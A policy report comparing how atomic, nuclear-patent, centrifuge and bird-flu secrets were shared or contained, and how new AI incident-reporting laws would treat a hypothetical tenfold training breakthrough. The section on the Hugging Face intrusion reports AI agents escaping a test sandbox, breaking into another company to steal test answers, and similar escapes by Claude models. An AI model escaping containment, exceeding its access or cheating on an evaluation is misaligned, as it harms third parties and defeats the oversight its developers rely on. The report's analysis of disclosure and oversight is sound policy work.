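The atomic partnership between the United States and Britain was already failing before 1946, when Congress is often said to have ended it. In a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Gordon Arneson notes that the sole aim of the Quebec Agreement was to finish the weapon quickly in wartime. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also promised each other full collaboration after Japan's defeat, but after Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible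 did not have an authenticated copy of that promise.

In November 1945 Harry Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another promise, of "full and effective cooperation". Britain, which had given up its atomic projects at home during the war, wanted help building reactors to make plutonium. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant handing over plant designs. The British complained that cooperation was neither full nor effective, and the committee's talks on a new agreement broke down in 1946.

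The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* turned this reluctance into law. Section 10 barred Americans from exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The same section directed officials to encourage the spread of scientific information, but the exception for weapons and materials covered nearly everything Britain wanted.

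Roosevelt had kept the Quebec Agreement from Congress. The congressional committee on atomic energy first heard a summary in May 1947, after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut Britain off. A secret promise between two leaders was a poor basis for a lasting duty to share, because Congress could override it without knowing it existed. A consortium of AI laboratories would have the same problem if one member's national law forbade what the charter required.

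A looser arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement on 7 January 1948. It allowed exchange only in agreed areas and as far as each country's laws permitted. The Americans had resumed negotiations largely because they were short of uranium, while British stockpiles were growing under a deal that split new ore equally. Britain meanwhile decided to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The American cut-off may have delayed that bomb, but it did not prevent it. It also gave Britain a reason to start a separate national project, which an AI consortium would want its members to avoid. Congress later loosened the restrictions slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951), which let the United States share some restricted data with other nations. A treaty of 1958 restored broad exchange with Britain on nuclear weapons.

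### Euratom's rules for nuclear inventions

The founders of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, wrote their sharing duties into a treaty that bound governments and could override a company's refusal to share. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets out the procedure in unusual detail.

When somebody files a patent application on a specifically nuclear subject, the national government asks the applicant for permission to send the contents to the European Commission. If the applicant agrees, the government sends them within three months of the filing date. If the applicant refuses, the government tells the Commission within the same three months that the application exists, without sending the contents. The Commission then has two months to request the contents, and if it does, the government asks the applicant again.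 If the applicant still refuses, the government must send the contents anyway, within eighteen months of filing.

The government has eighteen months to report that an application exists for an invention that is not specifically nuclear but is essential to nuclear energy. It must send the contents within another two months if the Commission asks for them. These duties do not apply if an agreement with a country or international organisation outside Euratom forbids the disclosure.

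The Commission must keep the application confidential and may use it only for documentation, unless the inventor consents or somebody obtains a licence. The treaty allows compulsory licences under strict conditions, with full compensation for the patent's owner. Euratom thus separates knowing about an invention from being allowed to use it, whereas a charter that requires twenty laboratories to share every breakthrough combines the two.

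A government that reports an application can ask for a secrecy grade, and must say how long the grade will probably be needed. The Commission passes the application to the other member states, which must protect it at that grade. The originating state can block this only for defence reasons, not to protect a company's lead.

A different procedure applies to findings from the Community's own research. If the Commission thinks that disclosing a finding could harm a member state's defence, it gives the finding a provisional security grade and informs the member states at once. They have three months to respond, after which the highest grade that any of them requests applies. Lowering the grade later requires a unanimous vote of the Council, where the governments meet.

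This protects the most cautious member but also pushes the whole system towards secrecy. Suppose that twenty members used the same rule for AI, and that each independently had a 5% chance of wanting a given finding classified. About 64% of findings would become secret, and the members would need unanimity to declassify any of them.

Euratom has some safeguards against unnecessary secrecy and against the leak or misuse of patent applications. A state that asks for secrecy must compensate the applicant for any resulting loss, and the Euratom Council's *Regulation (Euratom) No 3* (1958) allows secrecy grades only to the extent strictly necessary. The Community must pay for any damage if an application is leaked or misused after it reaches the Commission.

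That regulation also governs who may read the secrets. It sets four grades of secrecy, from "Eura-Restricted" to "Eura-Top Secret". A person must pass a security check and have a clear need for the information at work to see anything above the lowest grade. The person's home country normally carries out the check, and the Community cannot give one of its officials access if that country objects. For the two highest grades, officials must be able to list immediately everyone who has consulted a document.

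Euratom's arrangement comes closest of the five to a rule for the tenfold method. A member would tell a central body in confidence, other members could ask for a secrecy grade, and the knowledge would spread only after that. But the duty starts with a patent application, and AI companies usually keep their training methods as trade secrets, so most would never trigger it. The American law of 1946 closed this gap for atomic weapons by requiring inventors to report even what they did not patent. Euratom's eighteen months would also be too long for AI, because at the fastest rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the whole field would match a tenfold saving in about fifteen months.

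### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the Dutch town of Almelo to pool their work on gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. A centrifuge plant can produce fuel for power stations or, with more enrichment, material for bombs. Urenco, the company that grew out of the agreement, built one of its plants at Almelo.

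The three countries knew that the designs were dangerous. They signed a security agreement, published in the Dutch government's treaty series (Tractatenblad, 1970), that required each country to protect the others' secrets as it protected its own secrets of the same grade. No country could lower a grade without permission from the country of origin. The partners agreed on the grade each document would carry, but each relied on the others' national security services to protect it accordingly.

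Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who later ran his country's enrichment project, worked from 1972 to 1975 for FDO, an Amsterdam firm that helped to develop the Dutch centrifuges. The Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair* (1979), a secret Dutch government report, concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed, according to Argos (2004), a Dutch investigative radio programme that obtained the text. Khan may have seen drawings of the 4M, the most modern Dutch design in 1979, because FDO had probably also worked on how to manufacture it. People had previously assumed that he took only outdated designs.

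Pakistan also bought parts, so Khan did not need to carry everything in his head. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague, refers to the export of 6,500 special hard tubes from the Netherlands. The *WOB* collection from Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group against the arms trade, includes Khan's letters to former colleagues and a summary of FDO's dealings with Pakistan. The damage then spread well beyond Pakistan. Khan confessed in 2004 to having sold nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran, according to *Urenco/UCN Almelo*, a history of the Dutch plant by Kernenergie in Nederland.

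Poor security seems to have been the main cause of the leak. Sharing a secret among three countries triples the number of places it can leak from, but Khan could have obtained most of what the inquiry described even without the pooling. FDO worked for the Dutch centrifuge laboratory, and the Netherlands would have needed such a firm even if it had worked alone. The failure was that one employee of a subcontractor could learn everything the firm knew.

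Pooling did make the loss larger. In 1974 Khan also helped to translate German centrifuge documents at Almelo, which were in the Netherlands only because the partners shared their designs. The security of German secrets then depended on how well the Dutch supervised a Dutch subcontractor. The twenty laboratories would face the same weakest-member problem, which Urenco had with only three partners.

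Pooling also meant that the partners relied on one another to report breaches. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had told Britain about the breaches four years late. Margaret Thatcher replied that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials understood the significance of Khan's activities, according to Hansard (1980), the British parliamentary record. The three governments supervised Urenco through a Joint Committee, which a minister told the House of Commons had agreed in June 1979 to review security (Hansard, 1979). Another Hansard entry records that the committee had still not received the Dutch findings by its last meeting before the end of October.

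The Dutch parliament was not fully informed either. Its version of the report left out the 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, and the government did not publish the full report until December 2005. Some of this secrecy may have protected the design, but legislators judged the affair without knowing that Khan might have seen the newest machine. A consortium that contains dangerous knowledge therefore needs to strictly require its members to report leaks to each other within a much shorter time than Urenco's partners took.

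Better records would also have helped. The inquiry found only that Khan "may" have seen the 4M drawings. If people had followed the rules, a list of readers like the one in Euratom's regulation could have reduced that uncertainty, though it could not have recorded what colleagues told him in conversation.

The governments later found a way to export centrifuges without exporting the designs. *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012) reproduces a treaty that set the terms for an American joint venture using the European process, and a later treaty brought in France. Under what the industry calls "black box" supply, the customer can enrich uranium with the sealed centrifuges but may not open or study them. The supplier keeps the design and the manufacturing know-how.

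Black-box supply keeps the design from customers, but Khan worked for a firm that helped to develop the machines, where someone has to understand the design however well the finished product is sealed. For the tenfold method, the equivalent would be for the laboratory that found it to train models for the other members, who would get the better models without learning the method. The researchers who ran the training would still know it, and the other members would depend on a rival for their best models. Black-box supply can therefore reduce the number of people who know a secret, but it does not give the members equal power.

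### What would a "CERN for AI" publish?

People who propose an international AI laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI", which suggests open publication. The most detailed recent plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), would work quite differently. It proposes that middle-sized AI powers pool their chips, researchers and data so that they no longer depend on the United States or China. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

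The plan uses CERN mainly as a model for funding and governance. Members could regularly share research findings among themselves, and the partnership would have rules for sharing industrial secrets they developed together. The plan leaves open whether the finished models would be released to everyone, run by a central body or licensed, but assumes licensing for illustration. The partnership is also expected to strengthen its members' military capabilities, a purpose CERN's founders ruled out in the same sentence that required publication. Its disclosure rules would therefore be closer to Urenco's than to CERN's.

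The members would have a strong reason to keep a breakthrough from outsiders. According to the plan's figures for October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, while the United States had 1,079,000. With the tenfold method, the members' chips could do the work of 790,000, which would close most of the gap. If the members published the method, the United States would get the same tenfold gain and the gap would be as wide as before.

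The partnership would also look for such methods. Because its members cannot match American spending, Abecassis and his co-authors suggest that it could concentrate on algorithmic advances beyond today's methods, the kind of progress that *AI 2040* would discourage. They do not say who would decide that a finding was too dangerous to share among the members. They even count it as an advantage that states with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold the technology from others. That difficulty may well spread the benefits of AI more widely, but it is a serious weakness if the members ever need to contain a dangerous finding.

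*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a project led by the United States and its allies, with more emphasis on security. The partners would concentrate the largest training runs at heavily protected sites, and access to advanced chips would give countries and companies a reason to take part. These measures would do more to protect model weights than to protect algorithmic insights.

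Belfield's plan also relies on frontier AI needing enormous data centres that governments can find and count, and he accepts that significant algorithmic improvements would greatly weaken the case for it. The tenfold method would be such an improvement. If it leaked from the allied project, control over chips would give the allies much less power to keep others in the agreement.

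## Which laws already force dangerous findings to be disclosed, and what has gone wrong?

Some laws require AI laboratories to disclose information even if they never join a consortium. California has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union has its own reporting duty, and its officials can ask how a company trained a model.

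### What developers must report

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires developers to disclose different information to the public and to the state. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model.

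The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of "critical safety incidents". The large developers must also send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

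A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each cut as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The confidential reports are exempt from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need to know may read those about internal use. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks of doing so.

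New York's RAISE Act has almost the same definitions and redactions, according to the January 2026 text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The main difference is the deadline, which starts as soon as a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

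The EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signatories also send the AI Office a risk report on each model. They may redact it only if national security law requires them to, but they can leave much more out of the version they publish.

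| Rule | Who receives incident reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger, as in California |
| EU AI Act with its code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

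### Would a laboratory have to report the tenfold method?

The two state laws almost certainly would not force a laboratory to disclose a cheaper way to train models. Such a discovery does not count as an incident. The report that accompanies a new model covers matters such as its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but not how the company trained it. If the laboratory assessed the danger of using a model trained this way internally, it would have to send California a summary, but the summary could leave out the training method. SB 53 also makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights, but it has no matching requirement for algorithmic insights.

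The method could even put dangerous models outside the laws' scope. A model that used to need 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be just as capable with 3 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. Under SB 53, reporting incidents with models below the threshold is voluntary. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes.

The European rules require more disclosure. Under the AI Act, developers must document their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Officials could therefore read about the tenfold method after a company had used it in a model sold in Europe, but only if they knew to ask. A company that had just made the discovery would not have to tell them. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute,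 so a more efficient method would not automatically exempt a model from that classification.

A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed in June 2026 comes closest in the United States to a duty to report capability knowledge. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers of designated models would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities to the Department of Commerce, including evidence that a model can by itself speed up the development of more powerful AI. If an AI system had found the tenfold method, the laboratory would probably have to report that the system could do such research. It would have nothing to report if a human had found the method, although the method would be just as dangerous.

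Moran's bill would also require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill includes protections for sensitive information, but the deadline would leave officials little time to work out which details are safe to pass on.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 showed how narrow the state laws are, even for the events they were written to cover. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the intrusion had come from its own models.

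*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

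SB 53 was already in force, but Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report any of this. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Theft of model weights and loss of control, for example, count only if they lead to death or injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

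A company's lawyers could dispute each part of that definition. The agents escaped, but they may not have tried to hide it. The test was meant to provoke hacking, though not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to prove, because stealing some test answers is far removed from mass death. That may concede too much to the company, since SB 53 itself lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and these agents had done both. Still, a reporting rule shouldn't require this much interpretation before a company has to report. The company must establish whether its model was deceptive before it has to tell the state, even though the report is supposed to help the state find that out.

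Even a compulsory report would have told California little. It needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether internal use was involved. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would still want to know: how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. Some of the answers should go to a regulator rather than be published, since a step-by-step account of the escape could help someone repeat it. But Arnold and Llerena also point out that many of the best questions came from outside government, including from employees of OpenAI's competitors, who could ask them only because the basic facts were public.

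They propose requiring companies to report unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is hurt. A company busy containing an incident could send a brief notice first and a full report later. They also want regulators to see more of the models that companies use only internally. At present, a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, which discourages disclosure.

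OpenAI had a stronger duty in Europe. It has signed the code of practice, which requires signatories to report serious breaches within five days and counts cyberattacks by a model as breaches. But the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on such models only began in August.

### Could Congress replace the state laws?

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would create a federal reporting duty with a 72-hour deadline. Three of its four triggers, including loss of control, require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The Hugging Face intrusion would therefore probably have qualified.

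The bill would also give outsiders a way to see training methods. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. If the laboratory with the tenfold method were that large, its verifier could read the method even if the company announced nothing. But the bill handles efficiency gains badly, because it would let the official in charge raise the 10²⁶ threshold, when a discovery like this one is a reason to lower it.

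In exchange, states could no longer impose their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the press release on Capitol Releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

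Neither proposal had become law by then. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The state laws therefore still matter. The federal government also has blunter tools that need no new statute, such as the export controls it placed on two Anthropic models in June.

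### What companies share voluntarily

Rival laboratories exchange information mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share safety information, which the Forum describes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

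They share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break in; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

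The agreement therefore covers the news that a model trained by the tenfold method can break into well-defended networks, but it does not obviously cover the method itself. A member that received the method would break the limits on use if it built better products with it, but those limits would be hard to enforce because the member's engineers could not unlearn what they had read.

The Forum says that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no figures. It warns that companies will share less with one another if joining a discussion can trigger a duty to report to the government. It would rather leave near misses and early warnings to voluntary channels and keep compulsory reporting for narrowly defined incidents. The Forum's members are the companies that a broad duty would burden, so they have an obvious interest in this view. Their worry is still reasonable,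 but a legislature could address much of it by exempting what a company learns from another member. The Hugging Face case is a reason not to rely solely on voluntary channels for near misses, because under a narrow definition the most informative incident of the year may not have been reportable.

The White House added another voluntary arrangement on September 29, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these measures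 law later.

Information under the accord mostly moves upwards inside each company. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, but they did not promise to tell one another, the government or the public about particular findings. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. The auditor might learn of the tenfold method while checking the controls, but would have no reason under the accord to tell anyone except the company's board.

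The accord's language on hacking followed several voluntary disclosures. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got online from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed a test incident. Companies evidently sometimes report embarrassing events without a legal duty to do so, but outsiders cannot tell how many they leave out.

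### Antitrust law and the fear of talking to rivals

Competition law makes companies wary of going further. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

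An exchange of safety tests between companies would probably survive antitrust review. An agreement to stop work on dangerous models is riskier, because a court might see it as rivals conspiring to restrict output. Legal uncertainty can deter companies even from agreements that a court would uphold. A researcher who spots a flaw that affects every laboratory has to ask the lawyers before calling a counterpart elsewhere, and the lawyers have no clear rule to apply. They have had even less guidance since December 2024, when the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

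The best-documented example concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

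This is better evidence that companies fear antitrust law than that it endangers them. Nobody in this debate points to an AI company that got into trouble for sharing safety research. The companies also have commercial reasons to keep things from rivals, so antitrust may be a respectable excuse for a silence they would prefer anyway. Companies earlier gave the same reason for not sharing information about cyberattacks, and in 2014 the federal agencies issued a statement to reassure them. The statement did not protect anyone from private lawsuits or state claims, so in 2015 Congress passed a law saying that such sharing does not violate antitrust law. Even that protection is not entirely secure, since ArcaMax reports that a long-term renewal has been held up.

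Felstead would either extend the 2015 law to AI or amend an older statute on joint research. The older statute requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying projects and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow, time-limited exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger.

Members of both parties proposed a new safe harbour in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop the idea and who support the bill. The Act would protect companies that share information, help one another or jointly delay a model to address six listed risks. These include theft by hostile states, help with weapons, loss of human oversight, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. A company would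 have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address such a risk. It would also need internal controls on other uses of what it learned, and would have to notify the Department of Justice before joining a coordinated delay.

This safe harbour would help the twenty laboratories more with containment than with their charter. They could probably qualify if they agreed to delay models trained by the tenfold method because of a listed risk. But if they shared the method with each other, as the charter requires, they would have trouble showing that safety was their only purpose, since each would also get much cheaper training. The charter might still be lawful as joint research, but its members would be relying on the rule of reason. The laboratories are also in several countries, and American law would protect them only in American courts.

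### What happened when states collected software flaws

No government has yet required companies to report AI breakthroughs, so the closest evidence comes from laws on software vulnerabilities. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, makers of network products must report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, which is often too little time to fix them. The rules also forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

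Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares these reports with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published their study, *Sleight of Hand*, in 2023. Microsoft had reported in its *Digital Defense Report* (2022) that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws. It thought this probably reflected the first full year of the reporting rules.

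This evidence is circumstantial. It shows that the intelligence service has access and that attacks increased at the right time, but not that hackers used a particular flaw because a company had reported it. Attacks might also have increased because Chinese groups got better at finding flaws themselves. Still, a spy agency with early access to unrepaired flaws in widely used software would very likely use them.

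Companies also have reason to take the duty seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and first told the foundation that maintains it, as is usual in coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

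The European Union now has an even shorter deadline. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter. They warned that dozens of government bodies would have access to a live database of unrepaired flaws, which hackers would want to steal and intelligence agencies would be tempted to use. The experts also feared that researchers would stop reporting flaws to manufacturers if the reports went straight to governments. They wanted the law to require a report only once the manufacturer had a fix.

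The legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but reduced what a thief could gain from the reports. The duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker is already exploiting. The early warning can be brief, and the most detailed report can wait until a remedy is available. Manufacturers report through a common platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally informs its counterparts in other countries, but it may delay this on cybersecurity grounds for as long as strictly necessary. In exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only minimal information at first.

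These changes are sensible, but they only partly answer the objection. A flaw that one criminal group has quietly used is still valuable to others who have not heard of it, and a thief who obtains even a brief notice learns which product to examine. By early December 2026, the rules had been in force for less than three months, too short to judge whether the experts were right.

The European compromise depends on repairs, which make old entries in the database much less dangerous. Repairs can't do this for a register of AI training methods, so each new report would make the register more attractive to thieves. Governments that run or sponsor AI laboratories would also face the same temptation as China's intelligence service to use the reports. An authority could limit the damage by collecting only a short notice that a large efficiency gain exists and sending inspectors to read the method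 at the laboratory. A stolen notice would still reveal that such a gain is possible, but the thief would have to do the research to find the method.

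## How has biology handled research that is dangerous to publish?

In 2011 two teams of virologists made a dangerous influenza virus spread more easily between mammals and wanted to publish how they had done it. Governments and journal editors faced much the same choice as the security officer with the tenfold method.

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but about 60% of people with known infections had died. Health officials feared that it might evolve to spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin each produced a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The results suggested that the threat was real, but the papers might also help someone make such a virus on purpose.

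American policy calls such work dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both teams, did not know that the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their papers to *Nature* and *Science*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

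### A plan to tell only those who needed to know

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of scientists, lawyers and security experts, to review the papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight members began receiving the manuscripts by courier on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them after review. The other voting members and about two dozen non-voting members and advisers soon joined the review, so more than forty people helped decide whether the methods should stay secret.

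The board agreed unanimously that full publication would do more harm than good. It recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the statement of 20 December in which NIH announced this advice. The government also promised to set up a secure way to give the details to people with "a legitimate need". The advice was not binding, because the government had no authority over the journals.

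Under this plan for tiered access, everyone would learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but only approved scientists would learn how. The editors were willing to consider it only if flu researchers and health laboratories around the world had a way to get the missing details, according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). Meanwhile, leading flu researchers paused this kind of experiment, initially for 60 days and eventually for about a year.

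The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012 to look for a practical solution. They included the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating, and they read both the full and the shortened papers under tight security. The group could not say who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, or how laboratories around the world would keep the details secret. It thought a lasting system would need international agreement on security, governance and liability, which nobody could reach quickly. Some participants also doubted that secrecy would work at all, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had left out.

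Export law made partial secrecy harder still. Governments generally exempt basic research from export controls if scientists publish it openly. CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* reports that the papers lost this exemption once the researchers agreed to remove details, and American and Dutch controls took effect. When the board met again in March, foreign experts could read the revised papers only because both governments had issued special licences. NPR's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that they saw paper copies and had to hand them back.

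The plan also threatened an existing bargain over virus samples. Countries with outbreaks supply viruses to laboratories abroad and expect to share in the benefits of the research. If the United States held back results from those samples, these countries might stop sending them.

In March the board asked about progress on the secure channel, and officials said they had not yet found one. CIDRAP News reported that one member, Michael Imperiale, later called this a major reason the board changed its mind. In November the board was still describing a binary choice between open publication and severe government restrictions, such as classifying the work.

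These documents show that governments could not improvise a selective channel in about three months. They are weaker evidence that nobody could ever build one, and both the WHO group and the board thought that future cases might need it. More time would have helped with the licences and the list of approved readers, but it would not have stopped experts from working out the missing details themselves. If the tenfold method combines familiar techniques, experts could do the same when a consortium announces the result and withholds the details.

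### How the board came to reverse itself

At the March meeting the board had new material, including a classified security briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in nature. One of the authors explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets that caught it through the air than the board had feared. The members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

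The majority thought the revised papers would not allow anyone to cause harm in the near term. It also thought the details might help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that secrecy would damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on. The minority believed Fouchier's paper would be immediately useful to an attacker. It expected little benefit soon, because existing surveillance could not spot such a virus before it spread.

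Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, accused officials of planning the meeting to produce a reversal, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. NIH responded in a letter. Whoever was right, the vote shows how far qualified people can disagree after reading the same papers. The board later described such assessments as "informed but subjective", so the outcome depends heavily on the voting rule. Euratom gives its own research the highest secrecy grade that any member state requests. Under that rule, one dissenter would have been enough to restrict Fouchier's paper.

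Both papers appeared in 2012 with their methods included. The board still asked Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. *Nature* had commissioned its own risk assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors decided not to consider removing key details from any paper in future, so a government that wanted that compromise again could not get it from one of the world's leading journals.

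### The Dutch licence dispute

The United States had lifted its restrictions after the board's reversal, but Fouchier's own government, in the Netherlands, had not. In early April he apologised to a meeting in London for being unable to discuss his work in detail. He argued that it was basic research and therefore exempt. According to CIDRAP News (2012), he said on 18 April that he would send the paper to *Science* without applying for a permit.

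He soon gave way and applied for the licence under protest, and the Dutch government granted it before the end of the month. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court, arguing that he had never needed one. A district court ruled against the center in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds and did not decide whether the exemption for basic research covered the paper.

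The licence delayed publication by only a few weeks, but any international consortium could face a similar dispute. Two governments reached different decisions on the same manuscript, and the slower one could hold up everyone. If the tenfold method came from a laboratory in a country with similar rules, its researchers might break the law by obeying the charter.

### American rules from 2012 to 2025

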